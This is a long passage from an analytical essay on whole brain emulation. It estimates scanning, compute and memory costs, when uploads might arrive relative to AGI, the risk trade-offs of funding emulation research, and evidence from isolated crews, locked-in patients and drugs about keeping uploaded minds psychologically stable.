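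Software has improved a great deal since then. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, an AI system that judges whether a proposed neuron has a plausible shape, and reported that it made proofreading 84 times faster. Schons gives its speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and a human brain about 18 billion. If a proofreader paid $10 an hour had to supervise throughout, the mouse would cost $74 million and the human $180 billion, more than all of Dalrymple's microscopes. A human scan therefore needs software that can work almost unsupervised. Dalrymple considers this the easiest part of the project for AI to speed up, and the progress so far supports his view.

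E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins, so that software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a gap. In a small volume of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The markers identify cells, while Dalrymple's labels would identify receptors, so a scan could use both. But only living neurons can make the markers, so a human volunteer would need to receive the viruses before death. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the best virus injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells.

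### The mouse comes first

As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly has. The largest piece mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders have finished only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons. Current projects are trying to image ten cubic millimetres.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce one in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Both of his figures depend on methods that researchers have tried only on small samples.

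The mouse is also the first animal in which scientists would have to predict most neurons' activity from a scan, as Dalrymple proposes for people. They can record up to a million mouse neurons at once, but cannot film the rest because light penetrates only 1 to 1.5 millimetres into the brain.

Mice would make a better test than organoids because they have something like a personality. Even genetically identical mice raised in the same conditions differ in how anxious, curious and sociable they are, and these differences last. Researchers could therefore check whether an emulation was as timid as the scanned mouse and remembered the same maze, a kind of test that nobody has yet done with flies. If the emulation failed, they could change the method and try again with another mouse.

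### What a scan might miss

Sandberg was more worried about the research process than about any single technology. Like Byrnes, he expected it to be hard to tell why a simulation disagreed with the living tissue. He feared that researchers would keep adjusting the model's many parameters until it fitted the data, which would hide that something was missing from the model.

He suggested a test called the neural pretty-printer. Researchers would start with an artificial neural network whose calculations they understood, convert it into a realistic model of brain tissue, and produce fake scans of it. A second group would try to work out the original network from the scans. This would show whether the reconstruction works when all the ingredients are known, but it could not reveal an ingredient the designers had left out. Sandberg thought AI assistants could help run and check experiments, but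 that working out what was missing would still require a deep understanding of the field.

When asked how he would spend $1 billion, Dalrymple listed separate teams for the two ways of labelling proteins, a synchrotron beamline for brain imaging, better organoids, a few microscopes, and robotic assembly lines to make more microscopes. He also wanted to finish the worm emulation. One commenter would have finished the worm before starting on larger brains, because only an animal that behaves can show whether a scan captures the details that matter.

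Some tissue will also be lost in slicing and swelling. A commenter asked whether software could fill in a missing 1 per cent. Another replied that it depends on where the damage is, because much larger losses may have little effect if they are scattered, but losing 1 per cent of the brain's neurons in one place could destroy the thalamus, a relay on which the rest of the brain depends.

Researchers can correct a mistake with an organoid or a mouse by scanning another one, but they cannot do this with a particular person because the scan destroys the brain. The memo's examples of problems they might discover too late are an unlabeled protein, a region imaged too coarsely, and damage from the swelling. If they had kept the gel and the missing protein had survived, they might be able to stain the gel again for it. But they could no longer measure how that person's neurons behaved when alive,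 and swelling the tissue further would not restore a connection that the first slicing had destroyed.

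## The 2026 estimate of how fast, how many and how soon

Even if a scan succeeds and scientists know the rules by which every synapse changes, the upload still needs a computer, which determines how fast it thinks and how many copies its makers can afford. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most detailed attempt to work this out, concludes that uploads would be slow, expensive and late. Most of its arithmetic is in appendices of rough estimates that the AI model Claude helped to produce, so they are worth checking against the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues that supplied the starting figures.

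### Counting the operations

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore work out two cases. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fly model. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and includes synapses that weaken with use and recover over a few seconds. The memo uses the five-compartment version, although a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

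The program simulates the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second of experience. Each step takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse.

Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, so the total is also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. With 100 trillion synapses, a common lower estimate, the total would be about 40 per cent smaller.

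The memo measures computers in H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI. xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 of these chips, would be slightly too slow to run a human brain, because their ordinary circuits would supply only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at reduced precision. Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus could run one because its theoretical peak is about seven times what the calculation requires. But that peak depends on circuits that multiply dense grids of numbers, and a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for a simulation to use those circuits.

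Moving the data is harder still. If the program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it must move 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can move about three trillion bytes a second, so the program would need nine million chips, or 900,000 if clever programming cut the traffic tenfold.

Nearly all of that traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, using about 100 operations per signal, compared with 80,000 a second for continuous updating.

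On the figures above, this can reduce the total by a factor of 47 at most, not the several orders of magnitude that Zanichelli and colleagues expect even with five-compartment neurons. The program still has to advance every neuron at every step, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The memo assumes a factor of 25, because AI chips handle scattered updates badly.

### Memory sets the price

The computer must store every synapse, even idle ones that need no calculation. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Plasticity roughly doubles this, because the program must also record each synapse's recent history. Storing some of the numbers less precisely brings the total down to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the memo assumes it rents for $2 an hour.

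| Synapses deleted | Memory needed | Chips, by division | Chips in the memo | Cost per hour in the memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Some of the weakest | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most of the weakest | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The rounding is always downwards, but the assumption about deleting synapses matters more. The central figure of $40,000 an hour depends on engineers being able to discard enough weak synapses to save almost half the memory. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model, and nobody knows how much of a person's skill and judgement the weak synapses hold. Until someone finds out, $80,000 an hour is the safer estimate for current chips.

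Schons also estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 chips, though with the simplest kind of neuron. The agreement is not very surprising, since storing the synapses takes most of the memory in either case.

### Why five times and not a thousand

The chips running an upload have to stay in step with one another. To run it at N times human speed, they must finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the neurons alone take

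4.3 million × 345 ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 microseconds

| Speed-up | Time allowed per step | Time left for synapses and messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | None |

This is why the memo puts the limit at about five. At a speed-up of 100, a whole step lasts no longer than one message between chips. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured delay of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. At the thousandfold speed-up behind Salamon's four thousand years, light would travel only 30 metres in one step, less than the length of a large data centre.

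The fivefold limit is partly a matter of money. If the owners spread one upload over 200,000 chips, the neuron calculation would take about one microsecond and would no longer rule out speedups of 50 times or more. The upload would cost ten times as much per hour, but if it also ran ten times as fast, each hour of its experience would cost the same. A project could therefore run a few fast uploads instead of many slow ones, until messages became the bottleneck. The computer can hide some of the message time because signals also take time to cross a real brain. In Feng and colleagues' model the average delay is 76 steps, so the computer can send most signals early, while it works on something else. But the shortest delay is a single step, and those signals have to arrive by the next step.

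Other figures in the memo suggest that five times human speed is too high an estimate for 20,000 chips. If each neuron fires once a second and each synapse update moves 64 bytes, running the synapses at human speed means moving about 11 petabytes of data a second. The chips could move 60 petabytes a second under ideal conditions, but only 10 to 30 per cent of that, or 6 to 18 petabytes, when the data is scattered. That is enough for 0.6 to 1.7 times human speed, or one to three times if engineers delete the weak synapses. At one to three times human speed, a four-year lead would give each upload four to twelve years of subjective time.

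All of this describes current chips. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory traffic has sped up by a factor of 1.6 every two years, and connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. If those trends continued for twenty years, memory traffic would be about 110 times faster and connections about 29 times faster. Salamon was counting on similar hardware progress when she guessed that neuroscience would mature last. But the same delay would give AI developers twenty more years and the same improved hardware. Uploads that arrive soon will be slow, and fast ones will probably arrive long after AGI.

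### The largest simulations so far

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number, and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan. To emulate a brain at five times real time, engineers would have to run a much more complicated model 600 times as fast as this one.

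Feng and colleagues went further in September 2026, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. They describe how well the program uses extra computers, but not how its speed compares with a living brain's. It performed 24 million billion operations a second, about 1 per cent of the machines' theoretical maximum. The 11-microsecond estimate assumes that the chips work at their full rate. A program with more complicated neurons would spend more of its time calculating and less fetching data, but it would be unlikely to get close to that rate.

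One of Feng and colleagues' methods for saving memory would not work for an upload. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, the program can recreate them from a random-number formula whenever the neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original in a smaller test. The method works because the model's synapses are random and never change. Brain scans determine only how strongly one small region of the model connects to another. A real person's synapses record what that person has learned, so the computer has to store them individually. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because biologists don't yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

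Each of LineShine's computers has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, and an upload's quiet synapses could perhaps be stored in the ordinary memory. That would reduce the number of chips needed, but the upload would run more slowly.

### What a team would cost

Running an upload for $40,000 an hour at one to five times human speed works out to $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of the upload's experience. The memo compares this with $200 an hour for a senior professional, which makes the upload 40 to 200 times as expensive. The comparison treats every hour as working time. An upload that sleeps and rests like a person would cost several times more per hour of work, unless its owners kept restarting it from a rested state and accepted that it would forget what it had done since then.

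A hundred such uploads would need two million H100s and cost about $35 billion a year. If they ran at five times human speed, they would together experience 500 years each calendar year, at $70 million per year of experience. The memo cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the team would use 5 per cent of them. If its organisers could get only 1 per cent, they could run 20 uploads.

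The memo estimates that the same 20,000 H100s could instead serve between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. An upload would therefore be a very expensive way to do most work. It would be worth the money only if the organisers needed that particular person's judgement or values and could not just ask the person before the scan.

### Compressing an upload

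These prices might fall enormously if engineers could train a smaller artificial network to do what the emulation does, which is called distillation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure. That is about 600 times less than the memo's central estimate for an emulation with all the savings included. An artificial network could also use the H100's specialised circuits, which perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the network fitted in the chip's memory, one H100 could run it for $2 an hour, and an upload would be cheaper than an ordinary researcher.

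Carlsmith's estimate concerns general ability, though, and a network can be as able as a person without being that person. Engineers would have to run the full emulation and train the network on the results. They would get a great deal of information quickly if they could use the activity inside each brain region, but far less if they could use only what the upload said and did. The memo suggests that distilling the next few seconds of someone's responses may take fairly few resources. Distilling how a person's beliefs change over years looks much less promising, because the training data would have to include years of the upload's life.

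A year of experience costs $70 million at five times human speed, so a hundred years would cost $7 billion. A project that had already spent billions on a scan might afford that. Copies could live many of those years in parallel, but finding out how one person changes over a decade would still take two calendar years, however many chips the project had.

The result would also be an imitation, like the language model trained on a diary. It would be trained on much better data, but its makers still could not rely on it in situations that data did not cover.

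### When uploads might arrive

Schons expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* also says one could arrive within the decade. If that succeeds, Schons guesses the first convincing mouse emulation will follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

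The memo's summary gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date experts give for human emulation, slightly sooner than the forecast it quotes from Schons. It also assumes that he means a frozen emulation, but his definition includes changes in the wiring. He expects the first human emulations to be generic, so an upload of a chosen researcher would come later.

The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. By late 2026, AI models were proving conjectures that had been open for decades and writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which makes the shorter range look more likely. These advances also weaken the case for a team of uploaded theorists, because AI has made some of its greatest progress in mathematics, the work that stood to gain most from a very high speed-up.

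AI could speed up emulation too, and it already does much of the work of tracing neurons. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps and many involve preparing tissue, where chemical reactions limit the speed.

### If AGI builds the uploads

The memo also covers how long the job would take if a superintelligent AI did all the thinking. The AI would still have to wait for experiments.

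| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

Each stage mostly has to finish before the next can start, so the total is between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives six months as the very optimistic case and more than a year as the more realistic one.

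Learning how neurons change is the least certain part. Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them to see what had changed inside. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and each neuron yields only one measurement because preserving it kills it. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary, and nobody has tried to find the complete rules for how even one type of neuron changes.

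A superintelligent AI can't make neurons grow much faster, but it might replace some of these experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. Such simulations are currently far too slow. Simulating ten seconds of one chain of reactions in a single synapse took about 2,400 processor-hours, and learning happens over minutes to days. But an AI could invent better simulation methods.

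The mouse stage looks too short to prepare for a team of uploads. Organisers would want to know that an emulation stays sane and keeps learning normally for years. At five times human speed, simulating a year of a mouse's experience takes about two and a half months, so a single long test would use up most of the time allowed. If the test failed, the organisers would have to correct the rules and start again.

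An upload could therefore arrive a year or two after AGI if AGI's owners made uploading a priority. By then, they would have either solved the problem the uploads were meant to work on or survived that long without solving it.

### A halt to AI development

According to the memo, uploads might still matter in one situation. Governments would have to recognise that further AI development was too dangerous, agree on a worldwide halt, and maintain the halt until uploads were ready. The uploads would then have time to work without better AI arriving every few months to compete with them.

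Spending money on emulation now would help if it allowed uploads to arrive before a halt collapsed, when they would otherwise have arrived too late. Let h be the chance that the halt collapses in any given month. The chance that it lasts for T months is then e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Suppose that uploads take T months to build and that earlier spending brings them forward by D months. If D is small, the chance that the halt collapses during those D months is about

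h × D × e^(−hT)

When h is very small, the halt will probably last long enough anyway. When h is large, it will probably collapse before uploads arrive on either schedule. The gain is greatest in between, at h = 1/T, where the halt lasts on average exactly as long as the uploads take to build. Putting 1/T in place of h gives

greatest gain = D / (eT)

The memo sets T at 12 months. It estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months, or about nine days, because AGI would quickly redo most of the earlier work.

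0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 per cent

Since the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the memo uses 0.3 per cent. It then assumes a 10 per cent chance that uploads are useful at all and a 10 per cent chance that world politics would permit a halt. It also assumes that uploads would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent) by ten percentage points if they arrive in time.

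0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

On these numbers, $100 million would reduce the risk by three in a million. The formula is sound, but the inputs are guesses, and raising any one of the 10 per cent figures to 50 per cent would multiply the result by five.

The 12-month estimate also assumes that AGI already exists and can help build the uploads. If governments halted AI development before then, that help would be unavailable, and T might be closer to the two decades that Schons expects. But the money could also save much more time, and the formula depends only on the ratio of D to T. If a large research programme took two years off a twenty-year project, the greatest gain would be 2/(2.718 × 20), or about 3.7 per cent, which is four times the memo's maximum. An early halt is therefore a better argument for emulation research than the halt the memo considers, provided that governments could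 sustain it for about twenty years.

### Whether the research speeds up AI first

Emulation research could also do harm. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom pointed out that if uploads come first, humanity has to get through two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to superintelligent AI. If AI comes first and goes well, it can help with whatever follows. Making uploads first is therefore worthwhile only if they reduce the danger of the AI transition by more than the danger they add. Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the transition to uploads carries 10 per cent. Uploads would then have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. Bostrom also worried that the research might instead produce AI that used some of the brain's methods but lacked a person's values.

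Other opponents extend that worry to the whole field. They argue that researchers will learn how one type of neuron changes with experience, then how one brain region works, and so on for many years before they have a complete upload. Long before researchers can reproduce a decent person, they may understand enough about how brains learn to improve AI, and AI companies are better placed than anyone to use that knowledge. Opponents already see demand for it in Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that is looking for the brain's core algorithm. If opponents are right, the research does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects never get that far.

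The usual ways around this problem have drawbacks. Researchers could avoid studying how neurons learn, but they would get only a frozen emulation. They could fill the gaps in their knowledge by training parts of the model to perform well, but good performance is easier to train than a particular person's character, so the result might be capable without being very human. They could also work in secret, but that would be hard for a project that needs thousands of specialists, and others would learn that the methods work just from hearing that it had succeeded.

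The memo replies that neuroscience has contributed very little to recent AI, and estimates its share of AI progress at about 3 per cent. It also estimates that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The investment would therefore bring AGI forward by about a day, or four days on the highest estimate. Opponents can answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it hasn't yet discovered how brains learn, which is what emulation research aims to find out. The highest estimate does include a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds AI up by five years. But it assumes that emulation research is only as likely as average neuroscience research to produce that discovery, when it might be much more likely.

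On the memo's figures, $100 million reduces the risk of catastrophe by three in a million and brings AGI 0.8 days closer. Even that small acceleration could outweigh the benefit. The harm would cancel the benefit if losing a year of preparation raised the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, and most people who think AI could cause a catastrophe would expect a lost year to raise it by much more. If they accept the memo's figures, they should conclude that the investment is slightly harmful on balance, as well as poor value for money.

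Some people favour the research for other reasons. Carboncopies, a non-profit foundation that promotes whole-brain emulation, expects it to benefit medicine, neuroscience and humanity's long-term future. Schons first became interested because he hoped emulations would reduce the risks from AI. He is now less sure, given how fast AI is developing, and values them mainly as a way to understand brains and to try some experiments on a computer first. Byrnes fears that others would misuse knowledge of the brain's learning methods, but he has argued for mapping connectomes because a map can be useful without revealing those methods.

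As the next step, Schons recommends a project of about $100 million on insects or young fish to test which details an emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the work would be mapping and recording, but Schons also wants the project to include research on plasticity, which is the part that opponents would least like to see published.

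## Guaranteed calm: evidence from confined crews and from drugs

A team of uploads that costs $35 billion a year would be a poor investment if its members became depressed, stopped sleeping or began to distrust one another. Restarting an upload from a calm moment helps only until something upsets it again, so organisers need another source of calm. They could upload steady people, give the uploads good surroundings, or alter the emulated brains so that they are not easily upset. Nobody has tried any of this on an upload, but psychologists have studied carefully chosen people living in small sealed groups, and doctors routinely use drugs to change brain chemistry.

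### Six men in a sealed chamber

From June 2010 to November 2011, six healthy men lived in a 550-cubic-metre chamber in Moscow on a simulated flight to Mars and back. Russian, European and Chinese space agencies had selected them, and they had trained together. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) describes how they coped. Each week the men answered questions about mood, depression and conflict and took short reaction tests. They also wore wrist devices that recorded their movement and sleep.

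The crew did well on average. Depression scores averaged 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, and nobody left early or had a psychological emergency. But the six men reacted very differently from one another.

| Crew member | What happened to him |
|---|---|
| a | Split his sleep between the night and a daytime nap |
| b | Lived on a 25-hour cycle, so he drifted in and out of step with the others |
| c | No disturbance or distress |
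| d | No disturbance or distress |
| e | Some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, reaching mild or moderate depression in 8 of 74 |
| f | Worsening insomnia, and 64% of the crew's lapses in the reaction tests |

Crew members e and f also reported 85 per cent of the conflicts. Of the 49 conflicts the crew reported, 41 were with mission control and eight were between crew members. Mission controllers could tell the crew what to do, but an upload's organisers could also pause it, copy it or change its world, which gives it more to resent.

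The results are encouraging for choosing steady people. More than half of the variation in the men's answers came from lasting differences between them, and most of these differences appeared early. Organisers could therefore confine candidates for a few months before scanning anyone, then choose one steady person like c or d and copy that person instead of finding a hundred.

They would need to know who was really steady, though. Before the mission, the men took a test of how strongly they tended to present themselves in a good light. Crew member e scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. Three of the others reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weeks. Basner and colleagues acknowledge that others may have had symptoms like e's without admitting them. They did not measure stress hormones, which might have settled the question.

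They also did not test anything like research ability. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* offers some reassurance, citing several long simulations and Antarctic stays in which the group's average mental performance did not decline, although some people were more vulnerable, including those who were depressed, stressed or short of sleep.

### Winters in Antarctica

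Antarctic stations provide evidence from more people, and those people face real danger. USC's *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health* summarises a review of decades of research by Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld. As many as half of expedition members may have periods of depression, poor sleep, memory loss or anger, and about 5 per cent have symptoms that need treatment. Many of those who cope badly have no history of mental illness. Yet in a survey of Australians in Antarctica, good experiences were far more common than bad ones, and many people volunteer to go back.

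*Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* (Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues, 2024) followed 68 members of Japanese wintering parties. All were basically healthy, and the researchers had excluded anyone with even mild depression before departure. During the stay, 25 of the 68 crossed the questionnaire's threshold for mild depression at least once, and eight crossed the threshold for major depression. The study had no comparison group in Japan, so some of them might have crossed these thresholds at home.

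Those who became depressed had scored higher beforehand for neuroticism, a tendency to feel worried, irritable or easily hurt. Each extra point on a 12-point scale raised the odds of depression by about 39 per cent. Even very slight symptoms before departure raised the odds. Organisers could use these signs to pick candidates with a lower risk of depression, but they could not eliminate the risk.

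Screening can also miss serious trouble. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* describes a nine-person South African team in 2025 in which one member allegedly assaulted the base leader. Officials said evaluations before the trip had found no problems with anyone.

A group can deteriorate even when most of its members stay well. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a screened crew of 12 who spent ten months at Concordia, a French and Italian station. Four times during the stay, the crew answered questionnaires and wore sensors for two weeks to detect when two people were face to face within about a metre and a half. Loneliness, conflict and suspicious thoughts increased, while cohesion and people's ratings of their own work fell. The French and Italians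 increasingly kept to their own national groups.

More time spent close to others was associated with more conflict and suspicion. The sensors could not distinguish an argument from a friendly chat, so Cantisani and colleagues could not say whether contact caused the strain. They also studied only one crew, and cite research on three South Pole crews that developed very differently from one another.

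Some people who winter in Antarctica stay calm by caring less. This "psychological hibernation" helps them cope with darkness and confinement, according to the University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds*. On an earlier Concordia mission, the crew's positive feelings declined, and they relied less on both problem-solving and avoidance to cope. An upload in such a state might cause no trouble but also produce little research.

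The Antarctic figures also show how far ordinary steadiness is from a guarantee. Fukunishi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 5.2 per cent of Antarctic winterers developed a psychiatric disorder during their stay. Suppose an upload faces that risk in each year of experience, and that the years are independent. Its chance of staying well for a century is

(1 − 0.052)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005

or one in 200. For a 99 per cent chance of staying well that long, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 10,000, some 500 times lower. The real risk would not be constant, since someone who has been well for twenty years is probably steadier than average. But no study of confined people has lasted long enough to show whether anyone has a risk as low as one in 10,000.

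### What a better setting could change

*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists the main stresses of a polar winter as too little social variety, monotonous surroundings, confinement, limited privacy, and emotional and physical deprivation. Instead of a steel chamber, uploads could have a virtual world with daylight, open country, a house for each person and a town full of other uploads, though each additional resident would need thousands of chips. If crowding caused some of the conflict at Concordia, more space would help. Privacy would be harder to provide, because organisers will want to watch for early signs of trouble.

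Emulated minds could have better or worse contact with friends and family outside than a confined crew has, depending on the speed-up. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes four volunteers who left a simulated Mars habitat in Houston in October 2026 after 378 days without windows, outside sounds or real-time calls home. *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* (Whitt, 2026) gives the communication delays as 26 to 44 minutes. The volunteers thought the real challenge for Mars crews would be psychological, and they mentioned the unusual quiet inside and the shortage of personal time.

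An upload running a thousand times faster than its family would have the same problem during an ordinary phone call. If its sister paused for two seconds before answering, it would wait

2 seconds × 1,000 ≈ 33 minutes

At five times human speed, the pause would last ten seconds, and the organisers could slow the upload to normal speed for the call. They could slow a fast upload too, but it would then lose 1,000 hours of possible work during an hour's call.

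An upload would face burdens that polar crews do not. It would know that the scan had killed the original person, that other copies had an equal claim to the same memories and marriage, and that it might never go home. Polar crews know roughly when they will leave. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, cites an experiment in which people who expected 20 days of isolation were more likely to report anxiety and stress than people who expected four. The review reports that longer isolation generally brings worse psychological outcomes, and that people who spend only the summer in Antarctica fare much better than those who stay the winter. Summer visitors also have more light and can go outside, so the length of the stay may explain only part of the difference. Still, nothing in this research suggests that people become indifferent to isolation if it lasts long enough.

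### Living without a normal body

Some writers argue that an upload would also need a convincing body and a stimulating environment to stay sane, or even to communicate. Sandberg and Bostrom designed their virtual body partly for this reason. Others reply that some people with severe injuries cannot move or feel most of their bodies, and are unhappy about it, but are still sane and able to communicate.

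The closest natural test is locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. Most patients can still communicate by blinking and moving their eyes up and down. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' psychological well-being was generally reasonable or close to that of the wider population. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 patients. Of those who answered, 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships.

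The same survey also found a good deal of misery. Some 58 per cent of respondents would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia. Yoshiki and colleagues write that 27 to 68 per cent of patients across the studies had thought about suicide or euthanasia, but the higher figure seems to be a mistake, because their own table gives 68 per cent as the share of patients in the survey who had never thought of suicide. The other 32 per cent had, and 53 per cent had considered euthanasia. The true figures may be worse, because the patients in the poorest condition were probably the least able to take part.

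These surveys are good evidence that a person can stay sane with hardly any movement. They are much weaker evidence about losing sensation, because locked-in patients can generally still see, hear and feel. So an upload could probably cope with a clumsy body, but might not cope without senses. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients were in pain, and most of them had not told the clinical staff. If a badly modelled body caused an upload constant pain, the organisers could not rely on the upload to tell them.

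Patients seem to adapt with time. Two of four studies found that those who had been locked in longer reported a better quality of life, while the other two found no link. Yoshiki and colleagues suggest that this may be a "response shift", in which people change their priorities, their idea of a good life, and the scale they use to judge their lives. This is a healthy response to illness, but in an upload chosen for its values, the same process might produce calm by changing those values.

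Being content also did not mean that patients had much to do. Only 21 per cent of the respondents in the 65-patient survey spent most of the day on activities they considered important, whereas a team of uploads needs to be busy as well as content.

### Calm from a drug

Benzodiazepines, such as diazepam (Valium), calm people by strengthening the effect of GABA, the main chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another. They can relieve anxiety within an hour, but they also impair the formation of new memories. A person who has taken a large dose may hold a conversation and remember none of it the next day. Doctors sometimes give them before an unpleasant procedure to keep the patient from remembering it.

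A small change in inhibition can have a large effect because many neurons receive excitation and inhibition in nearly equal amounts. Suppose that a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition (invented figures), leaving a net signal of 10. If a drug strengthens the inhibition by 5 per cent, the net signal becomes

100 − (90 × 1.05) = 5.5

The drug almost halved the signal. Neurons all over the brain use GABA, including those that help form memories, so the drug weakens memory along with fear.

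Losing an hour of memories matters little to a patient having an operation, but a research team that took the same drug continuously would have trouble building on the previous day's work. At a high enough dose, its members would be little better off than frozen emulations.

Other chemical changes are subtler. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, slow the removal of serotonin from synapses and alter how people process emotion. Genes can have similar effects. A common variant of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, differs by a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. Some researchers have linked the variant to small differences in how people perform on tests of memory and attention, although studies disagree about them. A night without sleep also makes it harder to store what one has learned.

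A drug reaches receptors throughout the brain, but a programmer editing an emulation could strengthen inhibition only at the synapses that produce panic and leave those that store memories alone. This is the best reason to think uploads could be calm without the usual side effects. But the programmer would need to know which synapses produce panic and what else they do, and uploading was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary.

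Fear is also useful. A safety researcher who cannot feel alarmed may read an alarming result and carry on as before. The organisers would want to remove panic and keep caution, but nobody knows whether the brain produces the two separately. There is also the question of whether it would be wrong to impose calm on an upload.

### An error that acts like a drug

Accidental changes to brain chemistry can alter a person as much as deliberate ones. An emulation's makers might get the strength of one receptor slightly wrong, or leave out a hormone that affects learning. The upload might still speak fluently, recognise its friends and remember its childhood, but be more irritable than the original person, less able to learn, or unusually sure of itself.

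Brains are less sensitive to some other kinds of damage. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that the fast signals between neurons can tolerate errors better than the slower chemistry that governs learning and mood. An upload could therefore pass a long interview even though its mood and learning are wrong.
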